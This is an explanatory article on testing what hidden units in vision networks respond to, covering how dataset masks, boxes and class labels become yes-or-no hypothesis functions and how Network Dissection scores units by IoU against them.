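# Using labelled masks and bounding boxes to test what hidden units in vision networks respond to

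## Hidden units and the question of what they respond to

A vision network takes in the pixels of an image and outputs an answer, such as the name of an object or the kind of place shown. In between, parts of the network called hidden units, arranged in a series of layers, compute many intermediate values. Engineers don't decide what each hidden unit should represent. Training adjusts the whole network to improve its answers, and the units end up computing whatever helps produce better ones.

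Researchers can use labelled image datasets to test what a hidden unit responds to. COCO, PASCAL and ImageNet are large collections of photographs in which people have recorded what each image shows and, for many images, where in the image it is. To test whether a unit responds to dogs, researchers can compare the unit's activity with the recorded positions of dogs. Agreement across thousands of images is evidence that it does, but the strength of that evidence depends on several assumptions and on what "responds to" means.

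### Units, activation maps and receptive fields

In the simplest kind of layer, a unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a learned weight and adds up the products. In a common design, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which produce an activation of 0.666. Such a unit has one activation per image.

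A unit in a convolutional network outputs a grid of numbers, called its activation map. It applies the same small set of weights at each position, so it treats a pattern in the top left corner the same way as the same pattern in the bottom right. The unit is often called a channel. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, while others use that word for a single position in the grid. For the question about dogs, the whole channel is the natural unit, since a dog may stand anywhere in the picture.

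Activation maps get coarser with depth. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network design whose first layer has 96 units with maps of 55 by 55 positions. The last layer with maps, pool5, has 256 units with maps of only 6 by 6. It is followed by layers of 4,096 units, in which each unit gives a single number instead of a map.

Each position in a map depends on a limited region of the image, which *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) defines as the receptive field. The network's design limits this region to 195 pixels on a side for pool5. Zhou and colleagues also measured the region that matters in practice. They took the images that activated a unit most, made about 5,000 copies of each, with a small patch of noise in a different place in each copy, and recorded how much the activation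 changed. For pool5, the measured region was about 72 pixels on a side, roughly a seventh of the theoretical area. Even so, something well outside a grid cell's own share of the image can cause a high value in that cell.

Vision transformers, the other main family of networks, first cut the image into patches. The design introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) divides an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P by P pixels, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches has 196. The network turns each patch into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version, and updates all the vectors layer by layer. It also carries one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and from which it computes the final answer. To get an activation map, one picks one of the 768 entries, reads its value for every patch, and arranges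 the 196 values in the patches' original positions. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) describes this rearrangement, which leaves out the class token and lets the analyst treat the result much like a convolutional map.

The likeness has limits. *Vision Transformers for Dense Prediction* (2021) points out that each vector corresponds to one patch, but its receptive field is the whole image at every stage after the initial embedding. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that these networks still preserve spatial information. However, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, found that in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, some patches of featureless background take up information about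 the whole image from the class token. When they blocked that route, the average length of the abnormal vectors fell by 76%, while the vectors of ordinary patches shrank by less than 10%. In an affected network, a high value on a patch of empty sky may therefore reflect a dog elsewhere in the photograph.

### Object detectors in a scene classifier

The search for object units in this form also began with the study by Zhou and colleagues. They compared two convolutional networks of the same design. One was trained to sort 1.3 million ImageNet pictures into 1,000 object categories. The other was trained to sort 2.4 million pictures into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, street or art gallery, without any labels for the objects in them.

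The researchers asked people to identify what each unit responded to. They picked the 60 images that activated the unit most strongly, cut each down to the region that caused the activation, and showed the set to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A worker described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple colours and lines up to objects and whole scenes. Each set included three decoy images to catch inattentive workers. A unit's precision was the share of its images that fitted the theme, and the analysis of themes kept only units with precision above 75%, around 60% of the units in each layer.

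Many units in the scene network responded mainly to objects. In pool5, 15 units responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, each of these 6 to a different type of lamp. The scene network had more object units than the network trained on object labels. A plausible reason is that objects help identify scenes. When the researchers reduced pictures of bedrooms to the minimum the network still recognised, the bed remained in 87% of them. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). Still, 115 of the 256 units in pool5 detected no object, and the researchers did not rule out that textures or parts also helped the network recognise scenes.

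The researchers also took images from the SUN database, in which people had outlined every object, and checked how well a unit's active regions matched the outlines of the object it was supposed to detect. This check replaced a worker's impression with a comparison against labels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) based their whole method on it in *Network Dissection*, which automatically scores every unit against a long list of concepts.

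### Why the top images are not enough

The simplest way to form an idea of what a unit does is still to look at the images that activate it most. But if those images all show dogs on lawns, the unit may respond to dogs, grass, snouts, brown fur against green, or something that no English word covers. The images fit all of these explanations, and the viewer tends to pick the one that comes to mind first.

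Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on how networks compute their answers, treat this reliance on the viewer's prior beliefs as a substantial weakness. They add that the choice of dataset can change the interpretation. In an experiment on the language model BERT, annotators gave very different meanings to the same direction in the network's activity depending on which texts the top examples came from. They also point out that arbitrarily chosen directions often yield plausible themes, so a plausible theme is weak evidence that a unit is special. They conclude that a description from top examples is a hypothesis that needs a separate test.

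The top images also don't show how a unit responds to the rest. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit in AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and found that 59 of its top 60 images showed Monarch butterflies. This unit is a butterfly detector by the 75% rule. But the test set contained 1,241 pictures of Monarchs, and the network classified all of them correctly. The other 1,182 fell below the top 60, spread over the whole range of activation, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all.

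### The hypothesis function

A fair test has to include the images that leave a unit quiet, and it has to state the guess precisely enough for the guess to fail. A hypothesis function does both. For a given concept, it takes an image x and a position p and returns a yes or a no:

h(x, p) = 1 if the labels place the concept at position p of image x, and 0 otherwise.

Take one row of positions across a photograph of a dog on a lawn, with invented activations for some unit:

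| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | grass | grass | dog | dog | grass |
| h for "dog" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h for "grass" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit's activation | 0.1 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

In this photograph, the unit's activity fits the hypothesis "dog" but not "grass". A picture of a dog on a sofa would test whether the lawn was necessary for that activity. In a picture without a dog, h for "dog" is 0 everywhere, so any strong activity counts against the "dog" hypothesis. The function h depends only on the labels, so it can be used for any unit of any model.

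The name comes from Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018), whose *DeepBase* is a software system for running such comparisons. They write the function as h(d), where d is any input, including text. One of their examples returns 1 for each letter of the keyword SELECT in a database query and 0 for every other character. Most vision papers use other terms and symbols for the same thing. Bau and colleagues call it an annotation mask and write L_c(x) for concept c. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) call it a pixel-wise binary mask in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*.

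A precisely stated hypothesis can still match a unit by chance. A layer of 256 units and a list of 1,000 concepts make 256,000 pairs, and Sellam and colleagues warn that searching so many pairs for high scores will turn up some false positives. They suggest following up by editing the input to flip the hypothesis function's output, then checking that the unit's activity changes more than it does after an edit that leaves the function's output unchanged.

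### Four things that "responds to dogs" can mean

The weakest reading is that the unit is active on some dogs. A set of top images can establish this much, and little else.

A stronger claim is that the unit is active on most dogs. The proportion of dogs that activate it is called recall, or the hit rate. Another claim is that the unit is active only on dogs, which depends on the proportion of its active cases that are dogs. Either claim can be true without the other, and the two proportions differ widely for the butterfly unit. If only its top 60 images count as active, 98% of them are Monarchs, but these are only 5% of all the Monarchs. Gale and colleagues also tried the cut-off at which the unit best separates Monarchs from everything else. The score they report implies that the unit is then active on at least 82% of Monarchs, yet more than 99% of the images above this cut-off show something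 else. This is partly because only about one in 580 images showed a Monarch, so even a modest share of the other images far outnumbers the Monarchs.

Gale and colleagues say that whether to call such a unit a detector is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest, as a reasonable minimum, that hits should outnumber both misses and false alarms at some cut-off. They found no convincing detectors among the units they examined, and concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. This standard is hard to meet for a rare category, though, and a unit that fails it may still carry a good deal of information about butterflies.

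The last reading is that the network uses the unit to identify dogs, so changing the unit would change the network's answers about them. Agreement with labels cannot establish this, because a unit may respond reliably to dogs even if later layers don't use its output. Establishing it requires an intervention, such as ablation, which sets the unit's output to zero.

### Testing a unit and training a probe

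Probing also uses labels and is easy to confuse with this method. A probe, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, is a small model that learns to predict a concept from a network's hidden activity. A linear probe learns one weight for each unit in a layer, and together the weights define a direction, which is a new quantity that mixes many units. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known case in which the direction is the one that best separates pictures of animals with stripes from pictures of animals without them.

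Testing an existing unit involves no such fitting, because the unit was fixed before anyone compared it with the labels. A probe has hundreds or thousands of adjustable weights, so it can find a direction that predicts "dog" where no single unit does, but it can also fit accidental patterns in the data. A successful probe shows that the layer contains information about dogs, but not that the network has a part for dogs. Sharkey and colleagues stress that it also doesn't show that the network uses the concept at all. Once the probe is trained, its direction can be tested on new images in the same way as a channel.

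### From agreement to detection

If a unit's activation maps agree well with the hypothesis function for "dog", we still have to assume the following to conclude that the unit detects dogs.

- The labels are accurate, so that the regions they mark as dog contain dogs and the regions they leave unmarked do not.
- The comparison is fair, so that neither the coarse grid of the activation map nor the choice of cut-off creates or hides agreement.
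- The score is sound, in that it ranks the right concept above wrong ones, including concepts that are rare or cover few pixels.
- The list of concepts includes what the unit really responds to, and "dog" has not won only because "fur" was missing.
- The images are representative, with dogs in enough different settings, and enough pictures of other things, for the result to hold elsewhere.
- The unit is the right thing to test, rather than one fragment of a pattern that the network spreads over many units.
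- The unit plays a part in the network's output, if "detects" is to mean more than that its activity and the dogs coincide.

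## Turning masks, boxes and class labels into yes-or-no functions

Image datasets come with masks, bounding boxes or a single class label per picture. To test a unit, a researcher has to convert these into a yes or no for every position in every image. This is straightforward if annotators outlined every dog, but if they named only one object per picture or drew boxes around only some objects, the researcher has to decide what a missing label means. Counting unlabelled dogs as "no", for example, can make a unit that responds to every dog look unreliable.

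### Outlines in COCO

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) planned 91 categories of everyday objects for *Microsoft COCO* and first released outlines for 80. They left out hats and shoes because there were too many to outline, and mirrors, windows and doors because people could not label them consistently. Eight workers looked through each image for the categories, and eight marked the individual objects. One worker then outlined each object, and three to five others checked the outline.

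Each outline is a polygon. To build the function for "dog", a program fills in every dog polygon pixel by pixel, a step called rasterising, and merges the results:

h(x, p) = 1 if pixel p lies inside at least one dog outline in image x, and 0 otherwise.

The merged mask no longer records which dog a pixel belongs to. The test doesn't need this information, because a unit that responds to dogs should respond to both dogs when two lie side by side.

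Once COCO's workers had outlined 10 to 15 objects of one category in an image, they marked the rest as a single crowd region. COCO's scoring of object-detection programs ignores these regions because the workers didn't separate the individual objects in them. A hypothesis function doesn't need that separation, so it can reasonably be 1 there, though a cautious researcher can leave the region out. Setting it to 0 would be a mistake, because a unit that responds to people would then be penalized for responding to a crowd of them.

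COCO has masks only for "things", meaning countable objects, and not for what researchers call "stuff", such as grass, sky or walls. *COCO-Stuff* (Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2016) added 91 stuff classes to the same photographs. Software divided each image into 1,000 small regions that follow visible edges, and annotators painted over these regions with a brush. The existing object outlines stayed fixed, so annotators could add stuff only outside them. Each pixel ended up with one of 171 labels, except for the 6% marked "unlabeled".

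### Class labels and boxes in ImageNet

Each ImageNet picture, in both the training set and the 50,000-image validation set, has one class label, which does not give the object's position. A researcher can set h to 1 over the whole picture, which counts the lawn around a dog as dog, or drop p and compare the label with a single number per image, such as the highest value in the activation map. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, chose datasets with labelled pixels because a label for the whole image cannot show whether a feature is active on the object or on its surroundings.

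According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), annotators also drew boxes on every validation and test image and on a subset of the training images. Each box is the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the visible parts of one object. The annotators boxed every instance of the labelled class and nothing else, so if a picture labelled "tennis ball" also shows a retriever, only the ball has a box.

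The simplest function for a box is 1 inside it and 0 outside, which counts some background as object. The amount depends on the object's shape. A ball fills π/4 of its box, about 79%, while a thin pole at an angle fills almost none. Lin and colleagues show a tight box in which most of the pixels lie off the object, though they chose it as an illustration and give no average. But often only boxes are available. Lin and colleagues count more than 27,000 boxed objects in PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 categories, and fewer than 7,000 with detailed outlines.

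*Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced ImageNet-S, which has masks for about 40,000 of ImageNet's validation images and 9,000 of its training images. It covers 919 classes and leaves out those with no clear outline, such as bookshop and valley. On the validation images, annotators outlined all the objects they found from the 919 classes, then marked anything hard to make out as "ignore" and the remainder as "other". On the training images, they outlined only the class in the image's label and marked objects from the remaining 918 classes as "ignore". If a photograph labelled "ball" also showed a retriever, the function for "retriever" would therefore be 1 on the dog in a validation image but have no value there in a training image.

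### Several labels on one pixel

Bau and colleagues wanted to test units against colours, materials and textures as well as objects. No single dataset covered them all, so they merged five datasets into one, called Broden, and added colour names by computer.

| Type of concept | Concepts | Source | Images per concept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, PASCAL-Context | 491 |
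| Part | 234 | ADE20K, PASCAL-Part | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | Computed for every pixel | 59,250 |

Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. For "striped", h is 1 at every pixel of an image in the striped class, even where there are no stripes.

The other labels can overlap. PASCAL-Part has a label for the left front leg of a cat. If that leg is black, its pixels count as "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden, so three hypothesis functions are 1 at the same position. COCO-Stuff can't represent this because it allows only one label per pixel. The overlap is useful for testing what a unit responds to. A unit that is active on the cat's leg fits all three hypotheses, which can be distinguished by checking its activity on the cat's back, a horse's leg and a black car.

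### Fitting a mask to a coarse grid

A mask has a value for every pixel, but a unit's activation map may have only 6 by 6 positions, or one per transformer patch. Bau and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the mask. Shrinking the mask to the size of the map instead requires a rule for cells that the object only partly fills.

A common choice is the majority rule, which counts a cell as inside the mask if more than half of its pixels are. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, used it with masks from a segmentation model to find the features that represent a named object in an image generator. The rule is simple, but it can miss small or thin objects. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an upright pole 7 pixels wide never fills more than 7/16 of a patch. It is therefore left out of h however tall it is, and activity on the pole counts as a false alarm. Position also matters, because a square sign of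 16 by 16 pixels fills one patch if it lines up with the grid, but if it is centred on the corner where four patches meet, it fills only a quarter of each and is left out.

A looser rule counts every patch that the object touches. This keeps the pole but makes it at least 16 pixels wide, so a unit's activity beside the pole also counts as a match. A researcher can also store the share of each patch that the object covers, such as 0.44 for the pole. That loses the least information, but h is no longer a yes-or-no function, so the score must handle fractions.

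The last option is to leave out doubtful patches. Mencattini and colleagues studied features in DINOv2, which divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. They found the features with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to represent a layer's activity using a few active features out of many. In one measurement, they tested whether patches in the same labelled region activate similar features, and discarded unlabelled patches and those on the boundary between regions. The remaining patches have clear labels, but an object only one or two patches wide may have no patches left, so this rule favours large objects.

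### Parts, wholes and names

If annotators give each pixel one label, marking a car's wheels as "wheel" and the rest of it as "car", a function for "car" built directly from these labels returns "no" at the wheels. A unit that responds to the whole car is then marked wrong there. Counting a car's wheel pixels as "car" too, as in Broden, fixes this. General and specific names need the same treatment. *LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019), a dataset that labels more than 1,000 categories in COCO's photographs, gives the example of a canoe, which is also a boat.

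A broad label cannot be passed down to a narrower class. Caesar and colleagues point out that PASCAL-Context has both "bridge" and "footbridge". A region labelled "bridge" may be a footbridge whose annotator chose the broader word, so it should be assigned neither 1 nor 0 for "footbridge". They found a similar problem in the SIFT Flow dataset, where some annotators called a grassy field "grass" and others called it "field". To avoid such clashes, they fixed a list of mutually exclusive stuff classes before labelling began.

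Synonyms cause trouble when a dataset treats them as different things. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook". If the pictures of sunglasses are split evenly between the two classes, and a unit responds to every pair and to nothing else, half of its responses will count as errors when it is tested against either class. LVIS avoids this by defining each category as a set of synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. Bau and colleagues also merged labels that shared a synonym, and dropped positional words such as "left" and "top". They did not merge labels on the basis of 29 words that were too general, such as "machine" for a car.

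Even with one agreed name, someone has to decide what counts as an instance, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a television in a mirror is a television. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) faced these questions when they relabelled the ImageNet validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They included such objects but tagged them as renditions or reflections. A researcher can therefore build h with or without them, and check whether a unit for "gun" also responds to toys.

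### Unlabelled and absent

The function h is defined as 0 wherever the labels do not mark the concept. This is correct only if the annotators looked for the concept there and did not find it. Otherwise, 0 can mean either that the concept is absent or that nobody recorded it.

The error can be large. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the ImageNet validation images, allowing several labels per image. Among the pictures of desktop computers, 87% also showed a monitor and 78% a keyboard. If h for "keyboard" comes from the original labels, it is 0 throughout every picture labelled "desktop computer", so a unit that responds perfectly to keyboards is scored as wrong on about three quarters of these pictures.

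Missing labels can also make the worse of two units score higher. Suppose a dataset contains 100 dogs that cover equal areas, and the annotators missed 20 of them in the background. One unit covers all 100 dogs exactly. Its intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that are both active and labelled divided by the number that are either, is 80/100 = 0.8. Another unit covers exactly the 80 labelled dogs, so its IoU is 1 even though it misses the other 20.

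One remedy is to give doubtful pixels no value and leave them out of the score. Training routinely ignores pixels in this way. *Active Spatial Guidance* (2026) describes a set-up for ADE20K in which unlabelled pixels get the code −1 and do not affect the training loss. When testing units, though, activity on an ignored pixel can never count against a unit. If a unit for "chair" is also active on the dark clutter that annotators tend to skip, the score will not reflect it.

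COCO-Stuff marks a pixel "unlabeled" either when it belongs to none of the dataset's 171 classes or when the annotator could not tell what it showed. For "dog", h should be 0 in the first case, because the pixel is known not to be a dog, and undefined in the second. The dataset stores both cases under one code, so the safe choice is to ignore all of these pixels, which make up only 6% of the total.

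Broden needs a broader remedy because many of its images lack whole types of label. A picture from OpenSurfaces has labels for materials but none for objects, so if a cat unit responded to a cat in it, the response would count as a false alarm. Bau and colleagues therefore score a concept only on images with at least one label of the same type. They test "cat" on images with object labels and "striped" on images with texture labels. This removes the worst errors without extra labelling. However, the rule assumes that annotators who labelled one object in an image labelled every object on the list. ADE20K and PASCAL-Context had different annotators and vocabularies, so an object that is in only one dataset's vocabulary will count as absent from the other's images.

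Mencattini and colleagues used a stricter filter for one of their scores, comparing a feature with a class only on images that contain the class. This prevents unlabelled instances in other images from affecting the score, but it also ignores real errors in those images. For example, a feature for "dog" that is also active on teddy bears is penalised only if a teddy bear appears in the same image as a dog.

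LVIS has the most careful solution, which is to record absence as well as presence. Each category c has a positive set of images, in which annotators looked for every instance, and a negative set, in which they confirmed that there was none. For the negative set, up to five people looked at each randomly chosen image, and a single report of the category was enough to reject it. The hypothesis function follows directly:

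- h(x, p) = 1 if x is in the positive set and p lies inside an outline of c.
- h(x, p) = 0 if x is in the negative set, or if x is in the positive set, p lies outside every outline of c, and the annotators confirmed that they had found all the instances.
- h(x, p) has no value anywhere else.

The confirmation in the second rule was missing for 9% of positive cases, mostly crowded scenes. In these cases, activity inside the outlines can still count as correct, but activity outside them does not count as an error.

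Checking every category in every image would have been too much work, so each negative set holds only about 1% of the images. Gupta and colleagues tested whether such sparse labels are enough by scoring three object-detection programs on the same photographs with both COCO's labels and their own LVIS labels. Average precision, a score out of 100, was 34.1, 36.0 and 41.2 with COCO's labels and 34.4, 36.0 and 41.7 with LVIS's. This is good evidence that sparse labels are enough for detection programs, which are trained to report only the categories on a list. But a hidden unit may respond to all sorts of things, and if one of them appears in one image in a hundred, a negative set of 1,640 images will contain only about 16 examples of it.

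### How accurate the labels are

Even with a sound rule for missing labels, the existing labels may be wrong. ImageNet's errors come largely from how its makers collected it. They searched the internet for pictures of a class, then asked people whether each picture showed that class. Annotators given only the label "quill" accepted a picture of a feather boa, which is another ImageNet class.

Beyer and colleagues took candidates for their new labels from the predictions of several vision models. They kept the original label where every model's prediction matched it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each candidate. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left 3,163 images without a label. About 29% of the relabelled images had several objects or belonged to a class with a synonym elsewhere in the list.

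Volkov and colleagues went further, using a small trained team instead of crowd workers. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images need more than one label, and 3.8% contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. One picture originally labelled only "computer mouse" now has eight labels, including desk, keyboard and T-shirt. The 12% probably overstates the problem for broad concepts, because some of the errors are mix-ups between similar classes, such as two species of desert snake. These errors disappear when a researcher merges all the snake classes into "snake".

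Their dataset, ReImageNet, also has boxes for all the classes, which makes it a much better basis for hypothesis functions than the original boxes. Some objects are deliberately left unboxed. Annotators boxed only those that a person notices on first viewing the image, because labels for tiny objects depended on how hard each annotator looked. The boxes leave a moderate margin around the object, and a single box can cover five or more instances of a class, so the region where h is 1 includes extra background.

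The ImageNet-S masks probably miss objects too. Gao and colleagues corrected 296 wrongly labelled images and found 942 with missing labels, but only 9% of the images in their final validation set have more than one category, compared with 33.3% in ReImageNet. The smaller list of classes and objects with two valid names explain part of this gap. The rest suggests that some regions marked "other" contain objects from the 919 classes.

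COCO's outlines have different faults. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) looked through thousands of them for *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*. The edges are coarse because the outlines are polygons, which join a limited number of clicks with straight lines. The drawing tool could not cut holes, so a table seen through the handles of scissors counts as scissors. When a figurine stands in front of a television, some outlines of the television leave the figurine out and others include it. The validation set also contained 410 pairs of nearly identical masks, usually one object with two labels, such as an armchair labelled both "chair" and "couch".

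The same team corrected the masks with the help of a segmentation model and checked the whole validation set by hand. The number of objects in it rose from 36,781 to 40,689. In the training set, which they corrected only automatically, it rose from 860,001 to 1,093,027. Adding an object that had no outline corrects the hypothesis function h, which was 0 where it should have been 1. Other additions have little effect on h. For example, the original annotators sometimes drew one outline around several bananas, and splitting it into separate bananas leaves the merged mask almost unchanged.

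Gupta and colleagues measured how precise the outlines are by having two experts redraw 100 objects from each of three datasets, excluding very small ones, with professional image-editing tools. The average IoU between the original masks and the experts' was 0.83 to 0.87 for COCO, 0.84 to 0.88 for ADE20K, and 0.90 to 0.92 for LVIS. The experts also differed from each other, with an average IoU of 0.91 to 0.95 on the COCO objects. Errors of this size change little for a large object on a grid of 16 by 16 patches, because moving an edge by a few pixels rarely changes which patches are mostly inside it. But the same few pixels can determine whether a small or thin object appears in h at all.

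## Comparing an activation map with a mask, pixel by pixel

A hypothesis function gives a yes or no at every pixel, but a convolutional unit gives a number, its activation, at every cell of a coarse grid. To compare them, a researcher has to decide which activations count as a yes, bring both grids to the same size, and choose a score for the overlap. Bau and colleagues developed a method for this in Network Dissection that researchers still use. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, call Network Dissection the seminal work on matching units to concepts by location and describe its activation threshold as the common choice.

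### The procedure

Bau and colleagues treat each unit as if it were a program for outlining objects, and measure how well it outlines each concept in Broden. The procedure involves no training. For each unit, it has six steps:

1. Run the network on every image in Broden and record the unit's activation map.
2. Pool the values from all positions of all the maps, and find the threshold T that only 0.5% of them exceed.
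3. Enlarge each map to the size of the mask by bilinear interpolation.
4. Count a pixel as active if its interpolated value is at least T.
5. Compute the IoU between the active pixels and each of the 1,197 concepts over the whole dataset.
6. Label the unit with the highest-scoring concept, and call the unit a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

Each unit needs its own threshold because one unit's activations may peak at 5 and another's at 500. The threshold is set over the whole dataset rather than for each image, so a unit can be inactive on most images. If 0.5% of the cells in a unit's 6 by 6 maps exceed its threshold, that is an average of 18 cells per 100 images, so on average at least 82 of every 100 images have no cell above the threshold.

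Bau and colleagues use bilinear interpolation to fill in the pixels between grid values. They place each value at the centre of its receptive field and give every pixel a weighted average of the four nearest values, with more weight on the closer ones. Between neighbouring values of 4 and 0, a pixel a quarter of the way along gets 3 and a pixel halfway gets 2. A higher peak therefore produces a larger active region. A single cell surrounded by zeros produces an active region of about 0.6 cells if its value is twice the threshold, and about 1.6 cells if it is four times the threshold. As a result, the share of active pixels after enlargement is only roughly 0.5%. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) apply the threshold first and then enlarge the result.

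The score in step 5 is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here M_k(x) is the set of pixels in image x where unit k is active, and L_c(x) is the set where the hypothesis function for concept c is 1. The bars denote the number of pixels in both sets (∩) or in at least one (∪). An IoU of 0 means the sets don't overlap, and an IoU of 1 means they are identical.

Dataset-wide IoU sums the intersections and the unions over all images before dividing, so large objects count the most. Suppose a unit exactly covers a dog of 9,900 pixels in one image and doesn't activate at all in another image, which contains a dog of 100 pixels. Its dataset-wide IoU is 9,900/10,000 = 0.99, although the average of the two images' IoUs is 0.5.

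The IoU also depends on which images are included. Bau and colleagues include every image that has a label of the same type as the concept, while Fong and Vedaldi include only images that contain the concept. Suppose that, in pictures containing dogs, a unit is active on 600 dog pixels and 200 other pixels, and inactive on 200 dog pixels. Its IoU on these pictures is 600/1,000 = 0.6. If it is also active on 2,000 pixels in the pictures without dogs that Bau and colleagues would include, its IoU under their rule is 600/3,000 = 0.2. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

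Luck can affect step 6, especially for rare concepts. Some concepts in Broden have as few as ten images, so one or two patches of activity that happen to fall in the right place can raise a score. Fong and Vedaldi guard against this by choosing the best unit for each concept on one set of images and reporting its score on another, which Bau and colleagues don't do.

### An example on an 8 by 8 image

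In this example, an image of 8 by 8 pixels has a dog in the middle. The dog's mask covers 10 pixels, and its bounding box covers 16, in rows 3 to 6 and columns 3 to 6. A unit is active on 8 pixels. The table shows the part of the image that contains the dog and the active pixels.

| | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 | Column 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | background | background | dog, active | dog, active | outside box |
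| Row 4 | dog | dog, active | dog, active | dog, active | outside box, active |
| Row 5 | dog | background | background, active | dog, active | outside box |
| Row 6 | dog | background | background | dog | outside box |

Six of the eight active pixels are on the dog, one is on background inside the box, and one is outside the box. The union with the mask has 8 + 10 − 6 = 12 pixels, so the IoU is 6/12 = 0.50. With the box, the overlap is 7 and the union is 8 + 16 − 7 = 17, so the IoU is 7/17 = 0.41.

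A second unit is active on exactly the 16 pixels of the box, and a third is active on exactly the 10 pixels of the dog.

| Unit | IoU with the mask | IoU with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Active on 8 pixels, 6 of them dog | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Active on the whole box | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Active on exactly the dog | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Scoring against the box reverses the ranking of the last two units. The unit that follows the dog's outline loses more than a third of its score, while the unit that is also active on all the background inside the box gets a perfect score. IoU computed with boxes therefore measures how well a unit's activation fills a rectangle.

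Researchers use boxes in this way when they have nothing better. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies Network Dissection to chest X-rays to compare the number of detectors in different models, using a dataset with boxes for eight diseases and the usual settings of 0.5% and 0.04. Boxes are safer for this comparison than for judging a single unit, because every model is scored against the same boxes. However, a model whose units' activations spread into the area around a lesion would still have an advantage.

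### The highest possible score and the score from chance

The example has a large dog and a fairly active unit. In Broden, a unit is active on only about 0.5% of pixels, which limits the IoU it can reach.

La Rosa and Gilpin explain this by rewriting the union in the IoU as the active pixels plus the labelled pixels where the unit is inactive. For a given set of images, the number of active pixels is the same for every concept, so if two concepts overlap equally with the unit's activation, the larger one scores lower. In their illustration, a unit is active at three of six positions, and two concepts each overlap with it at two of them. One concept also covers two positions where the unit is inactive and scores 2/5, while the other covers only one such position and scores 2/4.

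To find the limit, let a be the share of pixels where the unit is active, q the share that the concept covers, and i the share in both. Then

IoU = i / (a + q − i)

The IoU rises with i, which cannot exceed the smaller of a and q. At that maximum, the smaller region lies entirely inside the larger one, so their union is the larger region. The IoU therefore cannot exceed the smaller of a/q and q/a.

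If activity and concept are independent, i is the product aq, and the IoU expected from chance is

aq / (a + q − aq)

For a = 0.005 and q = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.10 and the chance level is about 0.005. The same formulas give the values below. The last column shows how much of the unit's activity must fall on the concept to reach an IoU of 0.04.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU from chance | Activity on the concept needed for 0.04 |
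|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.001 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.003 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.004 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.005 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.005 | impossible |

A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the scored pixels cannot reach the 0.04 threshold, even if every active pixel lies on it. For example, if sky filled a fifth of the scored pixels, a unit that was active only on sky, and on every kind of sky, would fail the test.

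*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the cut-off of 0.04 surprisingly low and notes that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. The cut-off is strict for large concepts but lenient for small ones. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, it is nearly nine times the chance level and 40% of the maximum, and a unit that reaches it has 42% of its activity on the concept, which is a substantial match. The objection has force for a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, because a unit can then pass with 92% of its activity elsewhere.

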